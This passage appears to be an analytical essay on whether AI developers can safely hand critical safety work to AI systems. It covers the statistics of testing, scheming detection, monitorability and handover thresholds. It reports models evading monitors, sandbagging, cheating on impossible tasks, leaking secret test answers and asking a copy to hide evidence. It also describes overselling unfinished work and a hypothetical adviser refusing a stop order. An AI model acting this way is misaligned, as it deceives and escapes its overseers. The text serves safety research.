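Greenblatt also assumes that ordinary differences between testing and use are unlikely to make good tests highly misleading. One case suggests some caution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks. When staff began to use it, it failed in ways that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and later restored limited access. Better tests might have caught these problems earlier, so the case doesn't refute Greenblatt.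 But OpenAI found out which tests were missing by using the model, and a company can't safely learn that way after a handover.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the adviser completes *n* tasks without a serious failure. If the tasks are representative of its future work and each has the same independent chance of failure, then with 95% confidence:

*failure rate < about 3 ÷ n*

A system that failed on average once in every 1,000 tasks would complete 3,000 tasks without a failure only about 5% of the time. So 3,000 clean tasks are good evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

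The company's 100 reviewers can check 3,000 tasks in a day and a half. But the adviser's copies complete 10,000 tasks a day, so a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean ten serious failures a day. To show the rate is below one in a million, the company would need three million clean tasks, which would take the same reviewers 1,500 working days to check.

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common target for the most critical aircraft software is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also showed that a clean record is weak evidence of future reliability. Someone who starts with almost no idea of the failure rate and then sees a year without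 failures should put the chance of another failure-free year at only about 50%.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers whether engineers could avoid an impractical amount of testing by running several separately written versions of a program. The combination would be extremely reliable if the versions failed independently. But engineers would need an equally impractical amount of testing to show that the failures were independent.

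Aircraft makers rely heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and built the software. AI developers have much less of this evidence, because training produces a model's behaviour and nobody writes it line by line.

### What a clean record proves about a schemer

The 3 ÷ *n* rule doesn't work for a schemer, because its behaviour in tests isn't representative of what it would do with a real opportunity. To judge whether the AI is scheming, the company has to ask how likely a schemer would be to produce the same record.

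Suppose the staff think there is a 20% chance that the successor is scheming, and an honest system would always produce a clean record. If a schemer would produce one 90% of the time, then after a clean record:

*chance of scheming = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%*

If a schemer would produce one only 10% of the time:

*chance of scheming = (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%*

Neither calculation uses the number of tests. If the AI completes three million tasks that a schemer would also complete, the company's estimated probability that it is a schemer stays at about 20%. Passing a single test that most schemers would fail could lower that to 2.4%. It is hard to find such a test and to know how often a schemer would fail it.

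### Testing behaviour on new tasks

The simplest evidence comes from giving the AI tasks it never saw in training. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they used unseen tests to check whether their agents' fixes for alignment failures worked.

Staff can also set traps, such as leaving the answers to a test in an unprotected file to see whether the adviser uses them. Greenblatt expects traps to work well for catching an AI that wants a high score now, but a schemer with longer-term goals could leave the file alone and wait.

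The harder problem is to predict how the AI will behave on work that nobody can judge. Greenblatt suggests testing the effect of worse oversight. The company could train one version of the adviser with reviewers who spend ten minutes on each task, then have other reviewers spend a week on each result. If the careful reviewers find many faults that the hurried ones missed, the adviser has learned to satisfy hurried people. The company could repeat this with different amounts of oversight and tasks of different lengths to estimate how good oversight has to be for the adviser to behave well on tasks that nobody can check. Greenblatt doesn't expect the results to form a neat curve.

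A company could learn how AIs are likely to behave on a long project from a shorter trial. If the AIs will work alone for ten months after a handover, a two-month trial would leave the company to extrapolate only by a factor of five. But at 50 times human speed, the AIs would do more than eight years of work in those two months. People might need many months or even years to check it, at least for conceptual research, where checking can take about as long as doing the work.

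A company that keeps adjusting its AI until it passes also weakens its own evidence. In the earlier example, a schemer passes the test 10% of the time. The company might retrain any system that fails and test it again, allowing up to ten attempts in total. If the retraining changes how a schemer behaves in the test but not what it wants, and each attempt is independent, a schemer has a 65% chance of passing eventually. Someone told only that the AI passed in the end should think there is a 14% chance that it is scheming, compared with 2.4% if the company had allowed only one attempt.

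Greenblatt's remedy is to keep some unrelated tests out of the process and use them to check whether the improvements are real. He also prefers methods that people have some reason to expect to work over ones that merely raised the score. Even so, he doesn't think behavioural tests will provide a high level of assurance.

### Rediscovering known results

A company can remove recent safety research from an AI's training data, ask the AI to work on the same problems, and compare its answers with what people found. This lets staff judge long, difficult research without repeating it. Greenblatt suggests unpublished work would be particularly useful, and names two research organisations that have some, MIRI and CLR. This work may resemble the hard conceptual research people would want to hand over, and the AI is less likely to have read it.

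Kirgis and colleagues did something similar with two unpublished papers, and their agents' versions received clear rejections. So no one has yet given a good demonstration that AI can pass this kind of test on open-ended research. Newer models might do much better.

Success would be strong evidence for the capability condition but much weaker evidence for the trust condition, because a schemer that wanted to be put in charge of safety research would also have reason to rediscover the results. The answers might also remain in the training data, perhaps in a later paper that summarises them. Greenblatt expects research problems to provide less evidence about alignment than strategic decisions would, although decisions are harder to turn into a test.

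### Practising on deliberately misaligned models

Testing a detection method on models that researchers have deliberately given hidden goals can help estimate how often the method would miss a schemer, which ordinary tests don't establish.

Suppose the company builds 20 such models and its method catches all of them without wrongly accusing any honest model. Its miss rate could still be as high as 14% (with 95% confidence), because a method that missed 14% of schemers would catch 20 in a row about 5% of the time. With that miss rate, a successor that started with a 20% chance of scheming and passed the test would still have a 3.4% chance of scheming. To get that chance down to 0.11%, the company would have to catch about 670 misaligned models in a row, and the models would have to be different enough to count as separate trials.

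The 670 models in which researchers planted goals would also have to resemble a successor whose goals nobody planted. If the company's method relied on some trace left by the planting, it could catch all 670 and still miss the successor.

This is the same kind of problem as predicting behaviour on tasks that can't be checked, but here staff can change one thing at a time. They could plant goals in models by several unrelated methods, develop the detector using some of those methods, and test it on the others. They could also have a separate team build the models and try to evade the detector.

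### Looking at what happens inside

An AI model processes text as long lists of numbers called internal representations. Researchers can record these while a model tells the truth and while it lies, then train a simple program to tell the two apart. If the program also works on new statements, it may detect lies that people couldn't detect from the model's output alone.

In principle, a model's internals could provide some of the best evidence about a schemer, since a model that can control what it says may still leave traces of how it chose its words. This evidence could also be useful after a handover, when, as Greenblatt mentions, monitoring a model's internals for deceptive thoughts might supplement alignment.

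But people can't read the numbers directly, so they have to learn what a pattern means from cases where they already know the answer. Greenblatt argues more generally that people would first have to test any method that doesn't rely on behaviour against behaviour in some other setting, then find a reason to think that the method carries over. For example, a program that learned from models told to lie about geography might not recognise a model planning to sabotage a safety report.

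False alarms are a practical problem too. If the program wrongly flags 1% of honest work, the adviser's 10,000 daily tasks will produce about 100 false alarms a day. If developers train the model until the alarms stop, they may produce a model whose deception the program can't detect.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Developers can have another AI read it for signs of trouble. If the adviser writes that it will hide a bad result from the staff, developers can read its intention there instead of inferring it from many test scores.

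OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term *monitorability* for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves the plan unwritten.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak, quoted in The Stack, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute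 now".

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the company thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring, because a complicated plan to mislead OpenAI for months would probably take a lot of reasoning.

The evasion results mostly show what Astra can do when told to evade its monitors, and give little evidence of whether it would try to without being told. OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

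That is one of the more encouraging results of 2026, but the fall in monitorability makes it harder to interpret. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol, but the monitors noticed only 40% of Astra's misbehaviour and 80% of Sol's, Astra would also receive half as many flags. This may not be what happened, because OpenAI has other evidence of improvement, including tests of whether the model stays within its authorised scope. To find out, someone would have to measure how often the monitors in that simulation miss known misbehaviour by each model.

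Chains of thought may also become less informative for reasons unrelated to any model's motives. Astra uses a *looped* design, which lets it pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so do more of its thinking before it writes anything down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less alarmed by Astra itself than by the prospect that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people couldn't follow the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

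### When the AI recognises a test

Every kind of test becomes less useful if the AI can detect that it is being tested. Some models already write in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial or that they are probably being evaluated. A test may contain good clues, such as a company that doesn't exist or a password left in an unlikely place.

If an AI recognises that it is being tested, the results show only how it behaves when it thinks someone is watching. After a handover, the company needs to know how it behaves when it thinks it is unobserved. An AI that behaves better during a test isn't necessarily scheming, since people also drive more carefully during a driving test, but its results may still be a poor guide to how it will behave after the handover.

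Staff can look for remarks by the AI such as "this looks like a test," remove whatever gave the test away, and see whether the AI behaves worse. Greenblatt suggests building an entire fake world around the AI if necessary. But as AIs become harder to monitor, the absence of such remarks becomes weaker evidence that the AI was fooled, because it might have stopped mentioning what it noticed.

### What OpenAI says developers should show

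In many dangerous industries, a company has to make a *safety case* before it can operate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The company has to explain how its evidence supports its conclusion, so that others can look for weak steps in the reasoning.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed something similar for AI. Developers, it said, should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level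 of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main guidelines:

- Developers should check training tasks for flaws and avoid rewarding models that exploit them.
- They should track how often a model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- The automated graders used in training should not see a model's chain of thought, since a model that earns rewards for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide the rest.
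- Strong models should attack the isolated environments used for training, so that developers can find and close the gaps.
- Live monitors should look for misaligned actions, alert a person and pause the run if necessary. Developers should keep records of the model's activity that nobody can alter.

Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Developers would also need to be able to trace where they had used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade another model. This ability would matter a great deal to a company whose adviser had helped build the successor.

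These requirements are sensible, and two of them protect evidence that the company will need later. But most are precautions. A company could meet them all by showing that a possibly misaligned model was unlikely to escape or go unnoticed during training, and still know little about the model's goals. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model, and the managers with the veto would work for the company that wanted to finish the training run.

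OpenAI's leaders later proposed a broader rule. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed limit on capability. The criteria for the first limit would focus on monitorability. They left open how anyone would enforce the limits. They also argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people could understand.

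### How much evidence for which task

Using the same 0.1% limit on the risk of catastrophe, the company can work out how hard its tests must be for a schemer to pass. Suppose it initially estimates a 20% chance that the AI is scheming. The figures in the second column are invented, and the rest follow from them.

| Work handed over | Chance that a schemer would succeed despite other safeguards | Highest acceptable chance of scheming | How often a schemer could pass the company's tests |
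|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising log files | 0.5% | 20% | Always |
| Designing experiments that staff repeat | 5% | 2% | 1 time in 12 |
| Assessing the successor, with other AIs checking | 20% | 0.5% | 1 time in 50 |
| All critical work | 90% | 0.11% | 1 time in 225 |

For the log files, the company needs no more evidence about scheming than it started with. For the experiments, a good set of traps and a detector that had caught a few dozen varied test models might be enough. It is much harder to see how a company could currently support the last row. It would need either one extraordinarily good method, or several methods that a schemer would have to defeat separately and good reason to think those methods didn't share a flaw.

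OpenAI already varies what it relies on in a similar way. It says it depends more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Alignment becomes more important as the model gains wider access, and the model has to pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI doesn't publish a limit on how likely a model can be to scheme and still advance to the next stage.

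Greenblatt doubts that developers in a hurry will meet any fixed standard. He would like safety cases to decide when AI capabilities can advance, but thinks this is unlikely. He expects a responsible developer to ask instead whether deferring to the AI looks better than the alternatives. If a reckless competitor is three months behind, a company might hand over all its critical work on evidence that would justify only the third row of the table. Greenblatt accepts that this could be extremely risky.

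## Is an AI that does not scheme safe to defer to?

Suppose the company gathers enough evidence to be sure that the adviser isn't scheming, and then asks it whether the successor is safe. The adviser runs the easy experiments, skips a difficult one that would have exposed a serious fault, and reports that the investigation is complete. The company ends up with a dangerous successor even though the adviser wasn't plotting against it. The adviser had learned in training that reports win approval when they look finished.

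An AI that does all the critical work must not be a schemer, because a schemer that nobody could check would have the motive and the opportunity to do serious harm. But an AI can fail at the work without scheming. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* states in its definition of scheming that a non-scheming AI may still misbehave in isolated ways, such as by reward hacking.

In the Redwood Research essay on deference, Greenblatt thinks that if developers carry on as they are and defer to fairly weak AIs, somewhat more of the risk comes from non-scheming AIs that aren't aligned, wise or competent enough than from schemers. For a careful developer with months to spare, he thinks most of the remaining risk comes from schemers. Presumably this is because a careful developer can find and fix many of the other faults but can't detect a good schemer.

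### Effort, judgement, stability and correction

The AI has to try hard on work that nobody can check. It might be able to find the flaw in a long argument but not look for it, because its training never rewarded looking. Greenblatt worries about AIs that do the equivalent of 30 years of conceptual research and make much less progress than people would have in that time. The company might not notice, since it wouldn't know how much progress was possible.

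Effort achieves little if the AI's judgement is poor. An AI that chooses a strategy for managing AI risk gets almost no feedback to learn from, unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether the forecast was right. Greenblatt wants the AI to be open-minded and well calibrated, meaning that events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Even if the AI never sought power, some errors could be disastrous, such as rushing into an irreversible commitment.

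The AI also has to stay reliable over a huge amount of work and while interacting with other agents. Greenblatt imagines thousands or hundreds of thousands of copies working for months at about 50 times human speed. Copies that mostly read one another's writing could form an echo chamber, and an AI that readily updates on evidence might be easier for an outsider to mislead. Greenblatt guesses that building AIs that safely match top human experts for a month will be harder than getting them from a month to a decade.

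Finally, the AI must be willing to accept correction. For Greenblatt, this means that it follows the orders of a chosen group, tells the group the truth, doesn't manipulate the group, and lets the group change its instructions. The AI should also try to prevent the systems it builds from interfering with the group's control. An AI could lack this willingness without scheming. Suppose the company orders the adviser to stop its research, and the adviser openly refuses because it believes that a reckless competitor would then win. The adviser may have good motives, but nobody can stop it if it is wrong.

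Some people would prefer an AI that pursues good outcomes directly instead of taking orders. Greenblatt thinks this is substantially worse by default, because it adds difficulties and removes people's chance to change course.

If the company were 95% sure that the adviser met each of these four needs, considered separately, and the chances were independent, it would be only about 81% sure that the adviser met all four.

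### Cheating on impossible tasks

Some tests give a model a programming task that it can't complete honestly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites two results from such tests. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, according to Anthropic's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model), and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples, according to OpenAI's. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran the GPT-5.5 test and found a rate of 7% for the previous model, GPT-5.4.

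The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show which model is more honest. A model might cheat and admit it, or make an honest attempt and then lie about the result.

Anthropic also repeated its test with an instruction not to cheat:

| Model | Tried to cheat by default | Tried to cheat when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
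| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The last row is fairly encouraging, since a single instruction removed most of the cheating, but a company can only forbid the faults it has thought of. All these rates are multiples of 2.5 percentage points, which is what 40 attempts per model would produce. If the test was that small, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is only three attempts.

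Models also cheat outside programming. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 13.3% of impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and on 3.8% when told not to. The instruction didn't help with Opus 4.6, which cheated on 24.0% of the tasks without it and 31.6% with it.

Impossible tasks put unusual pressure on a model. Most ordinary work doesn't, but critical work might. If no available experiment can settle whether the successor is safe, the company needs the adviser to report that none can.

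Results from newer models are mixed. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

On the other side, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties and describes the more capable Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra also produced fewer serious flags than its tests of Sol. These are the developers' own assessments, and a model that poses little risk while people still check much of its work can be unfit to work without those checks.

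### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

Cheating also makes it hard to tell what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended on what METR did with the attempts in which it caught the model cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
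|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of these numbers robust. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR cautions that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

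A manager who checked only whether the tests passed would think Sol could handle tasks about 24 times as long as METR's standard method suggests. METR had other reasons to think Sol wasn't far ahead of its rivals, including the long-term trend and scores on other benchmarks. A company deciding whether to hand over its research might not have such a good outside check.

METR found it partly reassuring that the misbehaviour was so obvious. OpenAI had monitored its own use of the model closely, avoided training the model to make its reasoning look harmless, and told METR about internal incidents. If these practices revealed cheating, they would probably also reveal something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR might become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

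There was already some reason for this worry. In incidents that OpenAI reported, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. That is closer to scheming than exploiting a faulty test is, even if it served no long-term plan. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says this didn't lead it to change any conclusions.

### Work that only looks finished

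In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, Greenblatt complains about behaviour less dramatic than scheming. In his experience, AIs exaggerate what they have achieved, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to be done. He sees this mostly on large, difficult tasks whose results a program can't easily check.

For example, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", in which a language model that learns "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". The model often skipped substantial parts of the work and didn't mention this in its report. When an AI reviewer pointed out the omissions, models would make excuses, such as a time limit that didn't exist. But if Greenblatt simply asked whether the model had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

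Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects that training rewarded the models for work that looked good to the graders, and that they carried the resulting habits into real use. He doesn't think they have a coherent hidden goal or are sabotaging him. He would call a human colleague who behaved this way "pathologically dishonest", though he notes that traits that go together in people may not go together in AIs.

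A second AI can catch some of this, but Greenblatt found that reviewers often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for. Some write-ups convinced a reviewer even with that guidance. Models that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to more lenient reviews. A company that relies on AI systems to check one another should worry about this, because the checks can fail without collusion when reviewers sincerely believe a misleading report.

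Greenblatt also writes that models often seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check, a separate problem that bears directly on deference.

His account is based on his own experience, mostly with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He gives his AIs unusually hard tasks and lets them run for a long time without help. Other people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less, though it is less competent at loosely specified tasks. Opus 4.6 already seemed significantly better than Opus 4.5 at finishing what it started.

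Customers have noticed something similar. Fortune (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become "lazy", stopping its reasoning early and choosing the easiest actions over the best ones. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. If that is right, this laziness was a product mistake that the company could fix without solving a deeper problem in training.

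### The Basin of Good Deference

The first AIs to take over the critical work may not have to be excellent in all these ways. Greenblatt hopes they can start out adequate and make their successors better. In the Redwood Research essay on deference, he says AIs are in a "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the systems they create are more so, without causing a catastrophe along the way.

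The name suggests a ball in a bowl, which rolls towards the bottom if it starts inside the rim and away if it starts outside. Suppose the adviser exaggerates in 5% of its reports but honestly tries to train the habit out of its successor. The successor might exaggerate in 2% of its reports and try to reduce the habit further in the next system. An equally capable adviser whose main goal is to look successful might produce a successor that exaggerates just as often and hides it better.

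Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs with a good start successfully manage the risks at ">90%?" (the question mark is in the original). They might need only a small or moderate lead over outside risks, such as one month. The estimate does not include the chance of getting a good start. If that chance were 60%, and the AIs always failed without a good start, a 90% chance of success after one would mean about a 54% chance overall.

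Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he says it is unclear how the basin works or how easy it is to get into. If there is no such basin, people could defer to AIs on some tasks, but not on making further deference safe. He thinks a more plausible worry is that the basin exists but is very hard to reach.

Keeping AIs aligned and wise might also take a lot of extra research. Greenblatt says the effort could be negligible compared with the effort spent on making AIs more capable, or it could be ten times as large. If it is ten times as large, even well-meaning AIs might fall behind a competitor that skipped the extra work. He expects that methods will eventually exist that keep the extra effort small.

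His suggested target for the first AIs is the ability and judgement of top human experts in safety research and strategy. They should be aligned well enough that giving them the work is about as acceptable as giving it to a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers. He admits that nobody really knows what level would be enough.

One objection is that top safety experts disagree about almost everything important, so their level of judgement can't be good enough. Greenblatt mostly rejects this. He thinks judgement comparable to that of any of four prominent people in AI safety, Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, would probably be fine, even though the four disagree a great deal. Bad choices might make the work five times slower, but experiments could settle many disagreements, and the AIs could do enough work to try several strategies at once. He also points out that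 human researchers would have the same disagreements if they kept the work.

This is a good reply to someone who wants human alignment researchers to stay in charge. It is less convincing as evidence that the basin exists, because human experts work among people who can overrule them, and their judgement might be worse if no one could.

### A chain of ten generations

A company could ask the first trusted AI to build a safe superintelligence by itself. More plausibly, it could hand over the work in steps, as in the plan that *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* examines, with each agent helping to assess the next. If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, each step may be manageable. But the plan works only if the first agent is not scheming and every later step succeeds.

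Suppose there are ten steps and a failure at any of them is permanent. If each generation has an independent 98% chance of preserving alignment:

*chance that the chain holds = 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%*

For the chain to hold 99% of the time, each generation would need a success rate of about 99.9%. The result also depends on whether the steps get easier or harder:

| Chance that a generation fails to preserve alignment | Chance that all ten succeed |
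|---|---|
| 2% every time | 82% |
| 5% every time | 60% |
| 5% the first time, then half as much each time | 90% |
| 1% the first time, then 1.5 times as much each time | 27% |

Greenblatt hopes for the chain with halving failure rates, in which each generation is better than the last at aligning its successor. Failure rates might instead rise if the difficulty of aligning more capable systems grows faster than the AIs' ability to align them. Early success wouldn't reveal this danger, because after three generations the chain with rising rates has a 95% chance of being intact, compared with 91% for the chain with halving rates.

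The company would learn little from its own chain, even if it could be sure that all ten generations had succeeded. If it initially thought a constant 5% failure rate and one that halved with each generation were equally likely, ten successes would raise the probability of the halving rate from 50% to only about 60%.

A developer could learn more from many small chains of weak models. Suppose its staff ran 200 chains, gave each starting model a known fault, such as exaggerating in a certain share of its reports, and let each model design the training of the next. If 5% of the remaining chains failed in each generation, about nine would fail in the fourth. If the failure rate started at 5% and halved each generation, only about one would. A particularly good sign would be models finding and reporting faults that the staff hadn't told them about. If exaggeration became less common on easy tasks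 but not on hard ones, the models might only be learning to look better.

Weak models might fail this test because they can't yet do useful alignment research, so their failure wouldn't prove that stronger models would fail. Their success would also be inconclusive, because a method could work for every small chain and stop working at some higher level of capability. Undetected errors in the safety assessments could hide the change.

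### Will commercial pressure fix these problems?

People who are less worried can point out that customers don't want an AI that cheats or gives up early, so a company that sells one loses business and has good reason to fix the problem. The company also wants AIs that can do months of research on their own, and those AIs must stay on task and not mislead one another.

Greenblatt accepts much of this. In April 2026 he thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. Both forecasts are for tasks as difficult, relative to the models' abilities, as those he was giving them. He still thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is hardly easier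 than doing it.

The incentive is strongest when customers can quickly tell that something has gone wrong. A customer whose program doesn't run will complain the same day, but if the adviser gives up early on a hard question about the successor, the company may hear no complaints until it has built it. The Redwood Research essay on deference argues that companies also get little quick commercial benefit from good judgement in areas without feedback, or from alignment research that doesn't make their AIs more productive. Customers want an AI that follows instructions, but they rarely find out whether it would accept being switched off when it was convinced this was a terrible mistake.

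Companies may even have a reason to make an AI's judgement worse. An AI that understood its situation well and was honest about it might tell staff that their employer was behaving recklessly. Greenblatt worries that a company would train the AI not to say this, or avoid building AIs with such good judgement.

Commercial pressure also does not rule out scheming, since a schemer can be an excellent product while it waits for an opportunity. The pressure might make scheming more likely. If developers keep choosing the training methods whose models look best in use, they may favour models that still game their training but have learned to behave well where customers would notice.

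Greenblatt expects commercial incentives to drive a reasonable fraction of the work needed to make AI safe to defer to, but not enough of it. Researchers could test this by tracking how often new models exaggerate, both on ordinary coding jobs and on conceptual problems that experts have spent months checking. If the two rates fell together, there would be less reason to think that commercial incentives improve only the work whose results customers can see.

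## At what point should a handover happen?

Suppose the company decides to eventually hand its critical work to an AI. It could hand the work to the adviser now, to the successor once it is built, or to a far more capable AI after another year of building. A more capable AI would do the work better, but it would also be harder to contain and possibly more likely to scheme.

### Two thresholds

The *minimum handover capability* is the lowest level of capability at which aligned AI systems could do all the critical work. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen use this idea in a July 2026 alignment roadmap, which they call a very rough draft. The roadmap supplements *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040.

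A system at this level could at least automate AI research and development and continuing technical safety work, perhaps after some extra training in narrow skills. It could be this capable without being aligned. If it is a schemer, the company shouldn't put it in charge, even though it could do all the work the company needs.

The most important question is whether the minimum handover capability is below the maximum controllable capability, the highest level at which precautions still work without being too burdensome. For example, the adviser might score 100 on a scale of capability. If the minimum handover capability is 120 and the maximum controllable capability is 140, the company can build a system that scores 120 and study it for months with the precautions still in place. If the two numbers are swapped, the company has to build systems that score between 120 and 140, which it can't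 contain and which can't yet do the work.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect the minimum to be below the maximum, but they say this is uncertain. Suppose the company's staff think the minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 140, and the maximum anywhere from 110 to 150. On average, the maximum is ten points higher than the minimum, but if the two estimates are independent, there is about a 28% chance that the minimum is above the maximum.

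Nobody knows how capable AIs must be, at minimum, to be ready for a handover. Larsen is 80% confident that AIs at that level would speed up AI research labour by 5 to 100 times, and he says he is pretty uncertain even about that estimate. The minimum depends on how uneven AI abilities turn out to be. If AIs stay much worse at hard-to-check conceptual research than at programming, they may be far better programmers than any human by the time they are fit to take over.

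In the Redwood Research essay on deference, Greenblatt worries particularly about the ability to learn from as few examples as a top human expert needs. An AI with this ability could also train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime, so it would probably become very superhuman in most fields. Greenblatt tentatively thinks that a handover doesn't require this ability. If he is wrong, the minimum capability needed for one could be far above what people can contain.

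Developers can try to lower the minimum by training AIs specifically in the skills that would otherwise delay a handover, such as conceptual research and making decisions with little feedback. They could then hand over to a system that is weaker in other respects. But an AI with better conceptual reasoning may also be better at noticing that its goals differ from the developers' goals, and at planning around their tests. Successful scheming also takes skills such as hiding reasoning from monitors, though, which training in conceptual research might not improve much. The training could also speed up AI progress in general, so it isn't clearly a good idea.

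### The case for handing over at the minimum

Greenblatt and Larsen's recommendation applies to a situation they call Plan C, in which a responsible company is in the lead but competitors would overtake it within 1 to 12 months if it stopped. Its leaders are willing to make large sacrifices to slow down for several months, though they still lean towards carrying on.

The letter comes from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which ranks scenarios by how much effort the world puts into safety. Plan A allows about ten years of safety work under an international agreement, and Plan B allows one to three years secured by the US government. In Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months to use for safety work. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can, and in Plan E there is almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt's estimates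 of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% in Plan A to 75% in Plan E.

In Plan C, the company would keep building more capable systems under precautions until it reached the minimum handover capability. It would then stop increasing general capability and spend most of its lead on making that system aligned and good at safety work. It would hand over before using up its lead, because the AIs would need time too.

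A much earlier pause would achieve less per month because the AIs would be worse at research. If the AIs multiply the output of the company's safety researchers by two today and by ten at the minimum, a month of pause at the minimum produces five times as much research as a month today. Pausing later also lets the researchers study the system that will take over, instead of guessing from a weaker one.

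The reasons for not building smarter AIs before the handover are mostly about scheming and containment. Greenblatt and Larsen also think these AIs wouldn't get much more supervised research done, because they would have to wait for people to understand it.

Greenblatt argues that an AI at the minimum would not be too slow, because the human preparation takes most of the time. Suppose people need three months to make the handover safe, and the AIs then face work that would take people ten months. An AI that works 20 times as fast as people finishes in about two weeks, while one that works 500 times as fast finishes in less than a day. The whole project takes about three and a half months with the slower AI and three with the faster one. The slower AI can also decide, after more thought than people have time for, whether to build a faster one and hand over to that.

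Greenblatt and Larsen allow for exceptions. A company with a large lead would have room to slow down earlier as well. If foreign competitors were making progress mainly by stealing the company's models, an early slowdown would barely reduce its lead over them, because they would slow down too. If the company had a method that reliably prevented scheming at higher levels of capability, it might reasonably develop more capable AI before handing over.

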